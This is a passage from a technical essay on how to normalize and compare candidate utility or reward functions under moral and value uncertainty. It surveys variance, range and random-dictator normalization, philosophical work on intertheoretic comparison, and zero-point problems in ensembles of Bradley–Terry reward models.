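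An agent that takes many actions in sequence needs a different normalization. Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, trained such agents in small grid worlds based on trolley problems, where saving several people may mean killing one. For each theory, the agent estimates the long-run value of every action in a situation, assuming it will keep following its compromise policy. It computes the variance of these values across actions, averages the variance over the situations it meets, and divides the theory's values by the square root of that average. It then picks the action with the highest credence-weighted sum of the scaled values. The scale and the policy therefore depend on each other, but the variances stabilized in the experiments.

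Their formula subtracts each theory's average in the current situation, which doesn't affect how a sum ranks the actions. A minimum would use that average as its zero, so the zero would change from one situation to the next. If every available action were dreadful for human happiness, an average one would still score 0 on H.

### The equal-say argument

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues justify equalizing variance, rather than some other statistic, by a principle of equal say. The principle is that theories the decision-maker finds equally credible should have equal influence on her decisions. They want to avoid a kind of fanaticism. Suppose she is 99.9999% sure of utilitarianism and gives the rest of her credence to a view that forbids lying unless the lie does as much good as saving 10¹⁰⁰ lives. If she assumes that both views value a life equally and adds up their values weighted by credence,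 she should almost never lie, even to save billions of lives.

The article's example against range normalization is Sophie, who has 1% credence in an absolute ban on certain acts, including lying, and 99% credence in a utilitarianism whose scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. A murderer is at her door, and a lie would save her family of four. Range normalization makes lying as bad, on the absolute view, as the whole distance between the utilitarian extremes. Saving four people covers only about one part in five billion of that distance, so under this method Sophie shouldn't lie even if her credence in the ban were one in a hundred million. The absolute view has this much influence because it puts nearly all options at one of two levels a full range apart, while utilitarianism puts most options close together in the middle of its range. Variance normalization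 shrinks the absolute view's range relative to utilitarianism's. If half of all options are forbidden, for example, the absolute view's range is only two standard deviations.

They object that mean-to-maximum normalization treats a theory and its mirror image differently. Suppose one theory scores nine options 10 and one option 0, and another scores nine options 0 and one option 10. The gap between the average and the best score is 1 for the first theory and 9 for the second, so after normalization each point counts nine times as much under the first theory. Normalizing the gap between the worst score and the average has the opposite bias.

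They also give two formal arguments. One measures a theory's say by its distance from a theory that scores all options equally and so never affects a sum. We can write a theory's scores for n options as the coordinates of a point in n-dimensional space. The theories that score everything equally form a line, and the nearest point on it has every coordinate equal to the theory's own average μ. The distance to that point is

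√(Σᵢ (uᵢ − μ)²) = √n · σ,

with uᵢ the score of option i, so equal distance means equal variance. This is the ordinary straight-line distance. If we instead add up the coordinate differences, equal say requires an equal average distance from the median. If we take only the largest coordinate difference, it requires an equal range. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues find the straight-line distance most natural because it treats all directions alike, but they grant that this argument isn't enough by itself.

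The other argument borrows the idea of voting power, the chance that one vote decides an election. Suppose we don't know how credence is spread over theories, and we add a tiny amount of credence to one theory. The question is how much better the resulting choice is by that theory's standards. The chance that the extra credence reverses the order of two options is proportional to the gap between them on that theory, and so is the benefit of a reversal. The expected benefit is therefore proportional to the gap squared, and the average squared gap between two randomly drawn options is twice the variance of the options' values on that theory. If only the chance of a reversal counts, the same reasoning leads to mean-difference normalization. The theorem behind this argument assumes, among other things, that the ignorance is symmetric between options and that whether one option is available doesn't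 depend on which others are.

Variance is the only measure that both arguments can support, and in each case it follows from the assumptions the authors find most natural. They tentatively conclude that it is the best of the statistical methods. With a different notion of distance or voting power, the same proofs give a different answer.

### What the argument leaves out for a minimum

Every step above concerns weighted sums. The distance argument ignores any constant added to all of a theory's scores, which doesn't change the option a weighted sum picks. But adding 8 to H changed the minimum's choice from B to A.

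The starting premise fails too, because a candidate that scores everything equally can affect a minimum. In the option set with D at equal weight, the lowest standard scores were 0.45 for A and 0.54 for B. A candidate that is indifferent between all outcomes scores 0 everywhere when its average is set to zero. Adding it lowers the minimum to 0 for both A and B, so they tie.

A hard minimum ignores probabilities, so a little more credence in a candidate already on the list has no effect on its voting power. Variance normalization does not help Sophie either if she uses a minimum. If the absolute view forbids half of all options, lying scores −1 on that view. Refusing to lie loses four lives on the utilitarian view, which is a tiny fraction of a standard deviation when options differ by millions of lives. Refusing therefore has the higher minimum, however small her credence in the ban, unless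 her situation is already far below average on the utilitarian view.

A cautious agent that uses standard scores needs a separate reason to put the zero at the average. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues offer this choice only as a convenience, but when the agent takes a minimum, the choice amounts to assuming that an average outcome is equally good for every candidate. If most outcomes in the distribution are terrible for people and tolerable for a video company, those outcomes score about 0 for both, and the agent treats the terrible result for people as just as acceptable as the tolerable result for the company.

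Candidates with almost no preferences also cause problems here. W scores A and C at 5.001 and B at 5, which gives standard scores of 0.71 for A and C and −1.41 for B. B's lowest score drops to −1.41, so A wins. Ecoffet and Lehman add one millionth to each variance before taking the square root, so that a theory indifferent between all actions doesn't cause a division by zero. The same constant would raise W's score for B to −0.60, and B would win again. But this result depends on W's unit, as a cutoff for small ranges did, and multiplying W's numbers by 1,000 would make A win.

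### Ten copies of the same option

Suppose the system can save the videos of outcome A in any of ten file formats. Neither H nor V distinguishes between them, but a programmer who lists the options may list all ten. With equal weight on each of the twelve entries, the standard scores are:

| Option set | A (H, V) | B (H, V) | C (H, V) | Lowest scores | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | −1.22, 1.11 | 0, 0.20 | 1.22, −1.31 | −1.22, 0, −1.31 | B |
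| Ten copies of A, B, C | −0.42, 0.40 | 1.26, −0.91 | 2.94, −3.09 | −0.42, −0.91, −3.09 | A |

Six copies are enough to make A win. The mean falls from 6 to 3 on H and rises from 5.33 to 8.08 on V, because outcomes with few happy people and many videos have become normal. B therefore now counts as above average for happiness and below average for video. An equally weighted average of the standard scores picks B in both rows, because the two standard deviations shrink by similar amounts, to 2.38 and 2.29, so a designer who tested the method only with sums could miss the change.

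Copies can change the units too. *Moral Uncertainty* gives an example in which two theories both have variance 54 over four options. When the decision-maker notices that one option is really two, the variances become 59.2 and 66.2, and the second theory loses influence. The book proposes giving each option a size, so that splitting an option also splits its size. Ten file formats of the same outcome then share that outcome's weight, and B wins again.

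That works if someone knows how large the options are. Tarsney (2019), in *Normative uncertainty and social choice*, doubts that any natural definition of size would keep the result from depending implausibly on irrelevant facts. He was criticizing a different rule, the Borda count, which ranks options by how many others they beat, but that rule uses the same sizes.

The problem also arises with language models. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), adding near-duplicate answers to the data can shift the rewards that a standard method learns for them. One remedy, from *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025), gives an option less weight when it closely resembles others. Suppose the possible outcomes lie along a line from 0 to 1, and each option's weight is the share of the line that is closer to it than to any other option. Options at 0.1 and 0.5 then get weights of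 0.3 and 0.7. Adding a near-copy at 0.51 splits the 0.7 into 0.205 for the option at 0.5 and 0.495 for the copy.

*Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (2025) objects that such weights jump when near-copies become exact, and that close neighbours can receive very different weights, as here. This matters less for normalization than it might seem, since options with nearly equal scores can divide their joint weight in any way without changing the average or variance much. Choosing the distance measure is harder. It would have to place different file formats close together, and happy people far from videos of happy people, before anyone knew which candidate utility function was right.

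### Armstrong's comparison of five methods

*Intertheoretic utility comparison* compares range normalization, the three methods defined at the start of this section and minimum-to-mean normalization. All five fail to be independent of irrelevant alternatives, so adding an option that nobody picks can change the choice. They differ on other tests:

| Method | Treats u and −u alike | Ignores copies of a policy | Ignores irrelevant differences between worlds |
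|---|---|---|---|
| Range | yes | yes | yes |
| Mean-to-maximum | no | no | yes |
| Minimum-to-mean | no | no | yes |
| Mean-difference | yes | no | no |
| Variance | yes | no | no |

For the last test, Armstrong imagines two worlds that differ only in something no candidate cares about, such as the colour of the ink in a proposal. The agent learns which world it is in before it acts, so a policy lists an action for each world. Treating the two worlds as one shouldn't affect the normalization.

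Variance fails because splitting a world by an irrelevant detail can lower it. Suppose worlds 1 and 2 each have probability 1/2, and the agent's action is worth +1 or −1 to H in world 1 and +1 or −1 to V in world 2. Over random policies, each candidate's expected utility is +1/2 or −1/2, with variance 1/4. Now split world 2 by ink colour into two worlds of probability 1/4. V's expected utility becomes the sum of two independent terms of ±1/4, so its variance falls to 1/16 + 1/16 = 1/8. Its standard deviation falls by a factor of √2, so each point on V counts 41% more relative to H. If world 2 were split into a thousand equally likely worlds, each point would count about 32 times as much. V's best, worst and average expected utilities stay the same, so the other three methods pass.

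Armstrong calls this failure "a big worry" because it means an agent can't leave irrelevant variables out of its model. He found that range normalization had the best formal properties because it is the only method that passes all three tests.

The failure comes partly from taking the variance over complete policies. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' broad version and the averaging in Ecoffet and Lehman's agent both take the variance within each decision and then average across decisions. World 2 then contributes in proportion to its probability, not the square of its probability, and splitting it in two has no effect. Duplicating an option within a decision can still affect the result. Variance also has a practical advantage. One commenter on Armstrong's essay wants a method that an agent can apply by sampling, and thinks some form of variance is probably best. A sample gives a reasonable estimate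 of the spread but can easily miss the best or worst policy.

### The random dictator

Armstrong favoured mean-to-maximum but came to doubt the random policy that defines its mean. In *Best utility normalisation method to date?* (2019), he asks whether "random" means typing random characters or picking at random among results. If an agent produces one result by typing "A" and another by typing "B′", the first is more likely under random typing because it is shorter. If one option leads to twenty further choices, it is unclear whether that option counts once or twenty times. The random policy also includes actions that no candidate would recommend.

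One way to normalize the candidates is to use a random dictator, which picks one candidate at random according to their probabilities and follows that candidate's best policy. Each candidate's unit is the gap between the value it assigns to its own best policy and the value it assigns to the random dictator. For a minimum, the value it assigns to the random dictator is also its natural zero.

With H and V equally likely, the random dictator chooses A half the time and C half the time. This lottery is worth 6 on H and 5 on V, and the best outcome for each is worth 4 points more. The lowest normalized scores are −1 for A, 0 for B and −1 for C, so B wins. Including ten copies of A doesn't change the result, and neither does including D, which no dictator would choose.

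The video farm, which scores 20 on V and −10 on H, does change it. It becomes V's top-scoring option, so the random dictator's expected score is now 0 on H and 10.5 on V. The lowest scores become −0.16 for A and −0.47 for B, and A wins. A candidate utility function with extreme values can still change the scale for all the candidates.

One commenter worried that a random dictator would never choose an option that is everyone's second choice. Armstrong replied that the random dictator is used only to set the scale. Suppose each candidate has a different favourite and scores it 1, a shared second choice 1/2 and everything else 0. Maximizing the normalized sum selects the second choice when there are more than two candidates, and maximizing the minimum selects it even when there are two.

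The method's main fault, which Armstrong himself describes, is that it counts a candidate's probability twice. Suppose V has probability 0.9 and H has 0.1. The random dictator usually does what V recommends, so it scores 8.2 on V and 2.8 on H. It falls short of the best score by 0.8 on V and 7.2 on H, so normalization makes each point on V count nine times as much as a point on H. A weighted sum also multiplies by the probabilities, which gives V another factor of nine. V therefore has 81 times the influence of H, the square of the ratio of their probabilities.

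Probabilities affect the result here through the scale, even though a hard minimum is supposed to ignore them. With these numbers A's lowest score is −0.11 and B's is −2.75, so A wins. Ten equally likely candidates, nine agreeing with V and one with H, have the same effect, although duplicating a candidate normally doesn't change a minimum. Armstrong says the obvious fixes make the result jump abruptly in certain cases, and he isn't sure how serious the problem is. A commenter notes that taking the agent's own final choice as the new baseline and repeating the process would make the double counting worse.

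Another commenter raises a problem for an agent that normalizes before learning how many lives the universe can support. Total utilitarianism ranks outcomes by the total well-being of everyone who ever lives, so its stakes grow with that number. If the universe turns out bigger than expected, the agent puts nearly all its effort into total utilitarianism, and if it turns out smaller, almost none.

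In an invented example, the stakes for total utilitarianism are 1 in a small universe, which has a probability of 99%, and 1,000 in a large one. Normalization divides by the expected stakes, 10.99, so the stakes become about 91 if the agent learns that the universe is large and about 0.09 if it is small. A rival theory about keeping promises has stakes of 1 either way. Under a minimum, total utilitarianism would determine nearly every choice in the large universe whenever it scored below zero, and would rarely matter in the small one. A fundamental prior doesn't prevent this, because the stakes change even though the scale stays fixed.

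Armstrong suggested in reply that the agent could normalize separately for each possible size of the universe. The stakes would then be 1 in both the small and the large universe, so learning the size would cause no swing. But a single life would count a thousand times less in the large universe. The separate scales would also no longer average to the scale the agent would have used before it knew the size. This is the choice between broad and narrow normalization again, with universes in place of decisions. Armstrong asked whether there was an obvious improvement and said he would think more about it.

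## Comparing value across moral theories and across extensions of one concept

Range and variance normalization use only the pattern of a candidate's numbers. Moral philosophers have looked for methods that also use what the numbers measure. Someone unsure which of two moral theories is true has to ask how much a gain under one theory is worth under the other. Philosophers call this the problem of intertheoretic comparison.

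Armstrong's *Intertheoretic utility comparison* introduces the problem of comparing value across theories with total utilitarianism and average utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by people's average well-being instead of their total. In an otherwise empty universe, an agent can create either one very happy person or a thousand less happy ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the one person has a well-being of 10, each of the thousand has a well-being of 1, and the agent gives average utilitarianism a 99% probability and total utilitarianism 1%. The averages are 10 and 1, and the totals are 10 and 1,000. The expected value is 10 for the one person and 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 10.99 for the thousand. The agent therefore creates the thousand, as total utilitarianism recommends, even though it is 99% sure that theory is false.

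Armstrong then adds an option to create ten thousand people and a third theory, which multiplies average well-being by two to the power of the population. If each person had a well-being of 0.1, this theory would value the result at about 10³⁰⁰⁹, so a credence of one in 10³⁰⁰⁰ in the theory would be enough to determine the choice.

A minimum has the opposite fault. The lowest scores of the three options are 10, 1 and 0.1, so the agent creates one person. Average utilitarianism determines the choice because its numbers are the smallest, and it would do so even if the agent were 99% sure of one of the other theories.

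A better exchange rate doesn't obviously help. *Moral Uncertainty* cites the philosopher Brian Hedden's example of a policy that would raise the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion and halve average happiness. If one unit of average well-being counts the same as one unit of total well-being, an agent that maximizes expected value adopts the policy unless it is more than 99.99999999% sure of the average view. If one unit of average well-being instead counts as much as 6 billion units of the total, the agent adopts the policy when its credence in the total view is above one third. But if the policy would raise the population to 6 trillion instead of 24 billion, a credence of 0.1% is enough. Hedden concludes that for any exchange rate and any fall in happiness, the average view swamps the total view when the increase in population is small, and the total view swamps the average view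 when it is large.

### Equal stakes in every decision

Ted Lockhart's principle of equity among moral theories is range normalization applied to one decision at a time. He defends this as fair competition, comparing it to an election that counts all votes equally no matter how strongly the voters feel.

Sepielli (2006, *Review of Ted Lockhart, Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences*) finds it implausible to treat theories equally in a situation where one has much more at stake than another. Sepielli (2013, *Moral uncertainty and the principle of equity among moral theories*) adds that the equity principle makes the ranking of two acts depend on which other acts are available, as adding D did in the running example. The principle can also assign inconsistent values, making a point on V worth 4/3 points on H when only A and B are available, but one point when C is available too.

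He also objects that the principle can lead to a course of action that is worse on every theory. Here is an invented case, with credence 0.6 in theory S and 0.4 in theory T:

| Day | Option | S | T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | W | 1 | 0 |
| Monday | X | 0 | 10 |
| Tuesday | Y | 10 | 0 |
| Tuesday | Z | 0 | 1 |
| Tuesday | Disaster | −90 | 0 |

On Monday, W scores 0.6 after normalization and X scores 0.4, so the agent picks W. On Tuesday, the disaster widens S's range to 100 points, so Y scores 0.6 and Z scores 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 = 0.94, and the agent picks Z. Over the two days, the agent gets 1 point on each theory, whereas picking X and Y would have given it 10 on each.

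Sepielli's most basic objection to Lockhart's principle is that it is arbitrary, because nothing justifies equalizing the range in particular. The equal-say argument was an attempt to justify equalizing the variance instead. Sepielli also considers applying Lockhart's principle to all conceivable situations at once, and finds serious flaws in that version too.

*Moral Uncertainty* argues that a method using only the pattern of the numbers each theory assigns cannot fully account for how theories compare. For example, one form of utilitarianism might count only humans, while another counts all sentient creatures and values an animal's life at half a human's. A world of 100 humans is naturally worth 100 on both theories. Adding 800 animals leaves it at 100 on the humans-only theory and raises it to 500 on the other. Rescaling both theories to run from 0 to 100 keeps the 100 humans at 100 on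 the humans-only theory but lowers them to 20 on the other. A person who came to care about animals would then have to conclude that humans matter only a fifth as much as she had thought.

The book also describes a man who stops valuing art, then other people, then his own happiness. He naturally thinks that less is at stake each time. But if all theories have equal stakes, each loss makes his remaining values more important, until he loses the last one and the stakes suddenly drop to nothing. The book therefore uses variance normalization only for theories that have no real exchange rate, and uses other methods to find the exchange rates that do exist.

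### Using the cases on which theories agree

The humans-only example suggests comparing the two theories through whatever they have in common. Jacob Ross and Sepielli proposed finding a pair of options whose difference in value is the same on both theories and using that difference as the shared unit.

Comparing value across theories requires a test of when two differences in value are equal. Sepielli suggested that if two theories space three options in the same proportions, the gaps between those options are also equal in size. *Moral Uncertainty* shows that this test contradicts itself, using utilitarianism and prioritarianism, a theory that gives more weight to benefits for people who are worse off. In this example, prioritarianism adds up the square roots of people's years of life. Annie and Betty are both 16, and each will live nine more years if saved. On both theories, saving one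 woman instead of neither adds as much value as saving both instead of one. Each step is worth 25 − 16 = 9 utilitarian units and √25 − √16 = 1 prioritarian unit, so the test makes one prioritarian unit equal to nine utilitarian units. If the women are 64, both theories still space the options evenly, but the prioritarian step is √73 − √64, or about 0.54, so the test makes one prioritarian unit equal to about 16.5 utilitarian units. Sepielli has withdrawn the proposal.

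Tarsney's *Rationality and Moral Risk* (2017) compares theories by their content, including the claims that explain their values. If two theories both value beauty, for example, they should by default agree on the strength of the reasons to promote it. But suppose one theory counts a unit of pleasure as equal to a unit of knowledge, a second counts a unit of knowledge as equal to a unit of beauty, and a third counts a unit of beauty as equal to two of pleasure. If each unit keeps its value from one theory to the next, a unit of pleasure is worth two units of pleasure. Tarsney answers that a thing's value may differ between theories, but only if the agent has some belief that explains the difference. *Moral Uncertainty* replies that a sceptic about comparison denies that the agent needs any such belief.

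We can also compare two theories that have no values in common through a third theory that values what each of them values. In the book's example, Abel doesn't know whether pleasure matters, or artistic and scientific accomplishment, or both, but he is sure at what rate the two would trade off if both mattered. He can use that rate to compare the theory on which only pleasure matters with the theory on which only accomplishment does. A designer who knew how much happiness a video was worth, if videos mattered at all, could set V's unit in the same way.

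### A common currency

The commenter who proposed giving an extra dollar the same value on every theory noted a problem with theories that place almost no value on dollars. Normalizing them means dividing by a number close to zero, which makes their other values enormous. He suggested using a broad basket of resources instead, such as a small fraction of everything the agent owns.

He also found that he had made a sign error. Suppose a theory's utility is the logarithm of the money spent on it, so an extra dollar adds more utility when less has been spent. If the theory is rescaled to give that extra dollar a fixed value, its weight in a sum shrinks as spending on it falls. The agent then spends even less on it, and this repeats until the theory gets nothing. He still thought the method sane for learning someone's values, but not for moral uncertainty. Under a minimum over positive scores,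 a smaller scale makes a theory the lowest more often, so the agent would spend more on it.

The choice of unit can greatly change how an agent compares options. Suppose two hypotheses are equally likely, one on which a human life and a chicken's life have equal value, and one on which the human's is worth a million times more. If we set the value of a human life to 1 on both, a human is worth about two chickens on average. If we set the value of a chicken's life to 1 instead, a human is worth about 500,000. A minimum is even more sensitive to the unit. Suppose the agent can save either one human or n chickens, and saving nobody scores 0. With the human as the unit, saving the human scores 1 on both hypotheses and saving the chickens has a minimum score of n/1,000,000, so the agent saves the human unless there are more than a million chickens. With the chicken as the unit, the minimum scores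 are 1 for the human and n for the chickens, so the agent saves two chickens rather than one human.

*Moral Uncertainty* points out that average and total utilitarianism disagree even about private choices, such as whether a writer stops for a cup of tea, which look like neutral ground because most theories care little about them. One person's enjoyment adds the same amount to the total however many people exist, but it adds less to the average as the population grows. A currency also changes with the market. If the price of cameras halved, a dollar would buy twice as many videos, so each video would count half as much as before.

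### A scale that all theories share

William MacAskill has suggested that comparisons of value across moral theories rest on a real quantity. *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* (Carr 2021) summarizes his analogy with electric charge. We choose by convention whether to measure charge in coulombs or faradays, but an object has its charge whatever the unit. If options likewise have some amount of value, two moral theories are rival claims about that amount, and so they share one scale.

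This would make sense of theories that rank everything the same way and differ only in how much is at stake. In an example from *Moral Uncertainty*, Sophie values her friends and family above strangers, then comes to think that everyone matters equally. She might decide that personal relationships add no value, in which case her family matters less than she thought. Or she might decide that everyone is a kind of family to her, in which case strangers matter more than she thought. Both views are utilitarian and recommend the same acts, but more is at stake on the second.

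Having a shared scale doesn't mean we know where a particular theory lies on it. The book treats that position as another uncertainty and spreads credence over versions of the theory with different units. For example, a version of prioritarianism that values a year of healthy life in a rich country about as highly as utilitarianism does is far more plausible than one that values it a million times as highly. The agent can then use the probability of each version to calculate an expected value.

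A hard minimum can't use those probabilities. If the agent lists V and V divided by 10 as separate candidates, the smaller version gives the lower score whenever scores are positive. The lowest scores of A, B and C become 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, and A wins however improbable the smaller version is. If the list also includes H divided by 10, B wins again with 0.6. The outcome depends on how small a version of each candidate the agent lists, so hedging over units only moves the original problem to the choice of what to list.

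Some philosophers start from conditions on the final ranking of options. Riedener (2015), in *Maximising Expected Value Under Axiological Uncertainty*, considers an agent unsure which theory of moral value is right. For instance, a man with one pill can relieve either a person's mild pain or an animal's much greater pain, and doesn't know how much animals matter. Riedener's basic theorem is that a ranking of options under this uncertainty orders them by their expected value across theories if it meets the consistency conditions of von Neumann and Morgenstern and a Pareto condition, roughly that it follows the theories wherever they agree.

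The theorem assumes that the theories are precisely comparable, so it doesn't produce the exchange rates. Riedener argues that comparison is generally possible but that some plausible theories may not be precisely comparable, and he extends the theorem to cover them. A cautious agent that averages over chance before taking the minimum violates the theorem's consistency conditions, because it values a coin toss between two outcomes, each good on a different candidate, above either outcome. One that takes the minimum first violates the Pareto condition, because it can choose B over a gamble that is better on both candidates.

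### Doing without theories

Carr thinks these proposals face significant objections but leave some room for optimism. She prefers an approach of her own, which she published in 2020 and which drops the theories. The agent considers the true degree of moral value of an option a, whatever that is, and spreads its credence over the possible numbers:

expected value of a = Σ (credence that a's true value is λ) × λ.

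Every λ is a possible value of the same quantity, so the formula never compares one theory's numbers with another's.

Aboodi (2022), in *Normative Uncertainty without Unjustified Value Comparison*, replies that the agent still has to arrive at those numbers, and that a common unit needs a justification whether or not anyone mentions theories. He imagines a man who trusts two rival philosophers on whether it is permissible to eat fish. The man reads a blog post in which one recommends maximizing a certain function, and an old manuscript in which the other recommends a different one. He now has two functions without any theories, and he still has no reason to think the functions share a unit.

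Aboodi argues that the prospects for comparing value are better when one person builds every hypothesis herself. In Aboodi's example, Inti has conflicting intuitions about eating fish. She first supposes that animal suffering is negligible beside human concerns. She gives neutral acts, such as leaning slightly to the left, the value 0, eating the fish 1, and going without −1. She then supposes that animal suffering matters as much as human suffering and keeps the same unit. Going without is just as frustrating as before, so it still gets −1, but eating now gets −6. With equal credence in the two suppositions, eating has an expected value of −2.5 and abstaining −1, so she abstains. Aboodi uses the case to defend a common unit. But Inti has also kept a common zero, the neutral act, so she could take a minimum instead, which is −6 for eating and −1 for abstaining.

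### Units without levels

Nearly all this work aims to maximize expected value, which requires only comparable units. *Moral Uncertainty* calls two theories unit-comparable if it makes sense to say that the gap between two options on one theory is, for instance, three times the gap between two options on the other. It calls them level-comparable if it makes sense to say that an option has a higher value on one theory than some option has on the other. The book explicitly sets aside questions of level-comparability.

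Taking a minimum requires both units and levels to be comparable across theories, and a method for comparing units doesn't automatically make levels comparable. Even an empty universe, an apparently natural choice of zero, doesn't work for every theory. Total utilitarianism values it at 0, but average utilitarianism leaves its value undefined because there are no people to divide by.

Some theories share levels. The humans-only and all-creatures theories agree that an empty world is worth 0 and a world of 100 humans is worth 100, which fixes the zero and the unit. But the minimum still treats good and bad animal lives differently. Adding 800 flourishing animals to the 100 humans gives the world 100 on one theory and 500 on the other, so its lowest score stays at 100. If the animals instead suffer as much as they would have flourished, the scores are 100 and −300, so the lowest is −300. The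 agent would therefore go to great lengths to avoid making animals suffer, but wouldn't give up anything of value to humans to create animals with good lives. This asymmetry comes from the minimum itself, so further work on units or levels wouldn't remove it.

### Candidates that extend one concept

H and V should be easier to compare than two moral theories, because both are attempts to extend one concept from the same examples. We can call those examples the familiar cases. If the candidates agree there, we can rewrite V so that it matches H on two familiar cases, F and G, which H scores differently:

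V′(x) = a · V(x) + b, with a = (H(G) − H(F)) / (V(G) − V(F)) and b = H(F) − a · V(F).

This method calibrates the candidate utility functions on common ground, here the training examples. Assigning shared values to two examples fixes both the zero and the unit of each function, so a minimum can be taken across the functions.

Suppose there are three familiar cases. F1 is an empty room, F2 is a group of happy people filmed briefly, and F3 is the same group filmed for ten times as long.

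| Familiar case | H | V | V × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1: empty room | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| F2: happy people, short film | 5 | 0.5 | 5 |
| F3: happy people, long film | 5 | 5 | 50 |

Both candidates give F1 the value 0, so b = 0 whichever other case we use. Anchoring on F1 and F2 gives a = 5/0.5 = 10. The V scores of A, B and C become 90, 60 and 10, and C wins with a lowest score of 10. Anchoring on F1 and F3 gives a = 5/5 = 1, which leaves the V scores unchanged, so B wins with a lowest score of 6. F2 and F3 can't serve as a pair, because H gives them the same score and no positive factor can make their V scores equal.

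Instead of choosing among the three cases, a designer could use them all and take the factor that minimizes the sum of squared mismatches. That factor depends on how often each kind of case occurs in the data, just as variance normalization depended on the number of copies of an option. With one example of each case, the factor is 1.09 and B wins. With more than 125 short films for every long one, the factor passes 6 and C wins.

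Anchoring works when one factor and one constant make V match H on every familiar case, and H scores at least two of those cases differently. Every usable pair of anchors then gives the same answer. We can't tell from two familiar cases whether this condition holds, because if any two candidates rank two cases in the same order, we can make them match on both. With three cases, we can compare the ratios of the gaps. On H, the gap from F1 to F3 is the same as the gap from F1 to F2, but on V it is ten times as large, so the condition fails. The two CoinRun rewards meet the condition, since they were always equal on the training levels.

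When the candidates agree only on the order of the familiar cases, anchoring does little to settle how their units compare. H and V never rank two of the three cases in opposite orders, yet one pair of anchors makes V's unit ten times larger than another pair does. Carr considers theories that rank options without indicating how much better one is than another. She doubts that anyone should believe such a theory, since it couldn't capture the fact that giving $4,999 to a charity instead of $5,000 is slightly worse while bombing a school is far worse. She represents such a theory with every set of numbers that fits its order. The resulting decision rules are very permissive and generally forbid an option only if some alternative is at least as good on every theory and better on at least one. For H and V, this leaves A, B and C all acceptable.

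Candidates that fully agree on the familiar cases can still extend differently to new ones. Average and total utilitarianism, for example, agree exactly about every world with one person in it. Anchoring both theories on two such worlds gives a unique scale, but on that scale, taking the minimum always led to creating one person and ignoring the thousand.

Whether H and V agree in value or only in order depends on what the designer recorded. If the data had given F2 and F3 a score of 5 each, V wouldn't have fitted them. If the data show only that F2 and F3 are both better than F1, both candidates fit. Such coarse labels admit V without fixing its unit. The designer can ask a person whether F3 is better than F2, and by how much compared with F1. If the answer is "no better", that counts against V, and the agent may no longer need a unit for it.

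## What happens with learned reward functions

Developers of language models routinely ask people which of two answers to a prompt is better, but seldom by how much, and fit a reward model to the replies. The formula that turns these replies into scores only partly solves the problem of zeros and units.

### What pairwise comparisons determine

Most developers use the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If r(x, y) is the score for answer y to prompt x, the predicted probability that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ is

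P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)).

If two answers have equal scores, the model predicts that people will split evenly between them. If the scores differ by 1, it predicts that 73% of people will prefer the higher-scoring answer, and if they differ by 2, 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make people's actual choices as probable as possible by maximizing the average of log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where y⁺ is the answer the person preferred and y⁻ is the other one.

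Now add a number C(x) to the score of every answer to prompt x. The gap becomes

(r(x, y⁺) + C(x)) − (r(x, y⁻) + C(x)) = r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻),

so every prediction stays the same, and so does the fit. Since people only compare answers to the same prompt, C(x) can be a different number for each prompt. Multiplying the scores by a factor does change the fit, because doubling a gap of 1 raises the prediction from 73% to 88%. The comparisons therefore fix a unit but leave a separate zero free for every prompt.

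With a single reward model, the arbitrary zero point C(x) for each prompt does no harm, because a language model chooses its answer and not its prompt. But developers often train an ensemble of reward models for the same job, in the hope that they will make different mistakes. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, point out that if the models have different values of C(x), the minimum and the median of their scores are "meaningless".

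The running example shows why if we treat A, B and C as three answers to one prompt and H and V as two reward models. Adding 8 to H made the minimum pick A instead of B. The 8 is one possible value of C(x), so two training runs that fit people's choices equally well could differ by that amount. The constants may be different for the next prompt, and if they are large, the minimum may match one model's rewards on this prompt and the other's on the next.

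Adding a constant to one function's scores still doesn't change which option has the highest mean, but it can change the choice under rules that subtract a penalty for disagreement. For example, the mean minus half the variance gives −0.625 for A, 6 for B and −4.625 for C, so it picks B. With 8 added to H, it gives 9.375, 2 and −26.625, so it picks A.

### A penalty that sets the zero

Eisenstein and colleagues solve the problem during training. For each pair of answers they add a penalty proportional to the square of the summed scores,

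η · (r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻))²,

with η = 0.01. (Their printed formula adds this term to a quantity that training maximizes, which would push the sums away from zero. Their stated aim requires subtracting it.) Suppose a model scores two answers 7 and 5. Subtracting 6 from both leaves the gap at 2 and reduces the sum from 12 to 0. Since the comparisons are indifferent to C(x), even a small penalty is enough to decide it, and the zero ends up halfway between the two training answers.

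The reference point here is the average quality of the answers that people happened to compare. This works well for an ensemble whose members learn from the same comparisons, because they all share the same reference point. On prompts outside the training data, it depends on the network generalizing the pattern.

The penalty centres the scores of different reward models on zero, but this doesn't make them comparable if the models measure different things. Suppose one model learns helpfulness and another harmlessness. The penalty centres a harmlessness pair on zero whether both answers are dreadful or both are fine. If both are dreadful, the minimum treats a typical harmful answer to that prompt as no worse than a typically helpful one. A similar problem arises when a prompt has two pairs and nobody has compared an answer from one with an answer from the other. The penalty centres each pair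 on zero, as if both were equally good on average.

The zero is no longer arbitrary if annotators label single answers as good or bad. A model can then learn the log-odds that an answer is good, which are zero when good and bad are equally likely. Eisenstein and colleagues trained their factuality models on labels like these and combined the models without adjustment. Two such models have the same zero to the extent that their annotators have the same standard for "good".

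### How label noise sets the unit

The penalty acts on the sum of a pair's scores and leaves the gap alone, so the unit still comes from how consistently people choose. Suppose that an answer's true advantage is d, so that careful annotators prefer it with probability σ(d), and that a fraction ε of the labels are then flipped at random. The share of labels in its favour becomes

(1 − ε) · σ(d) + ε · (1 − σ(d)) = ε + (1 − 2ε) · σ(d).

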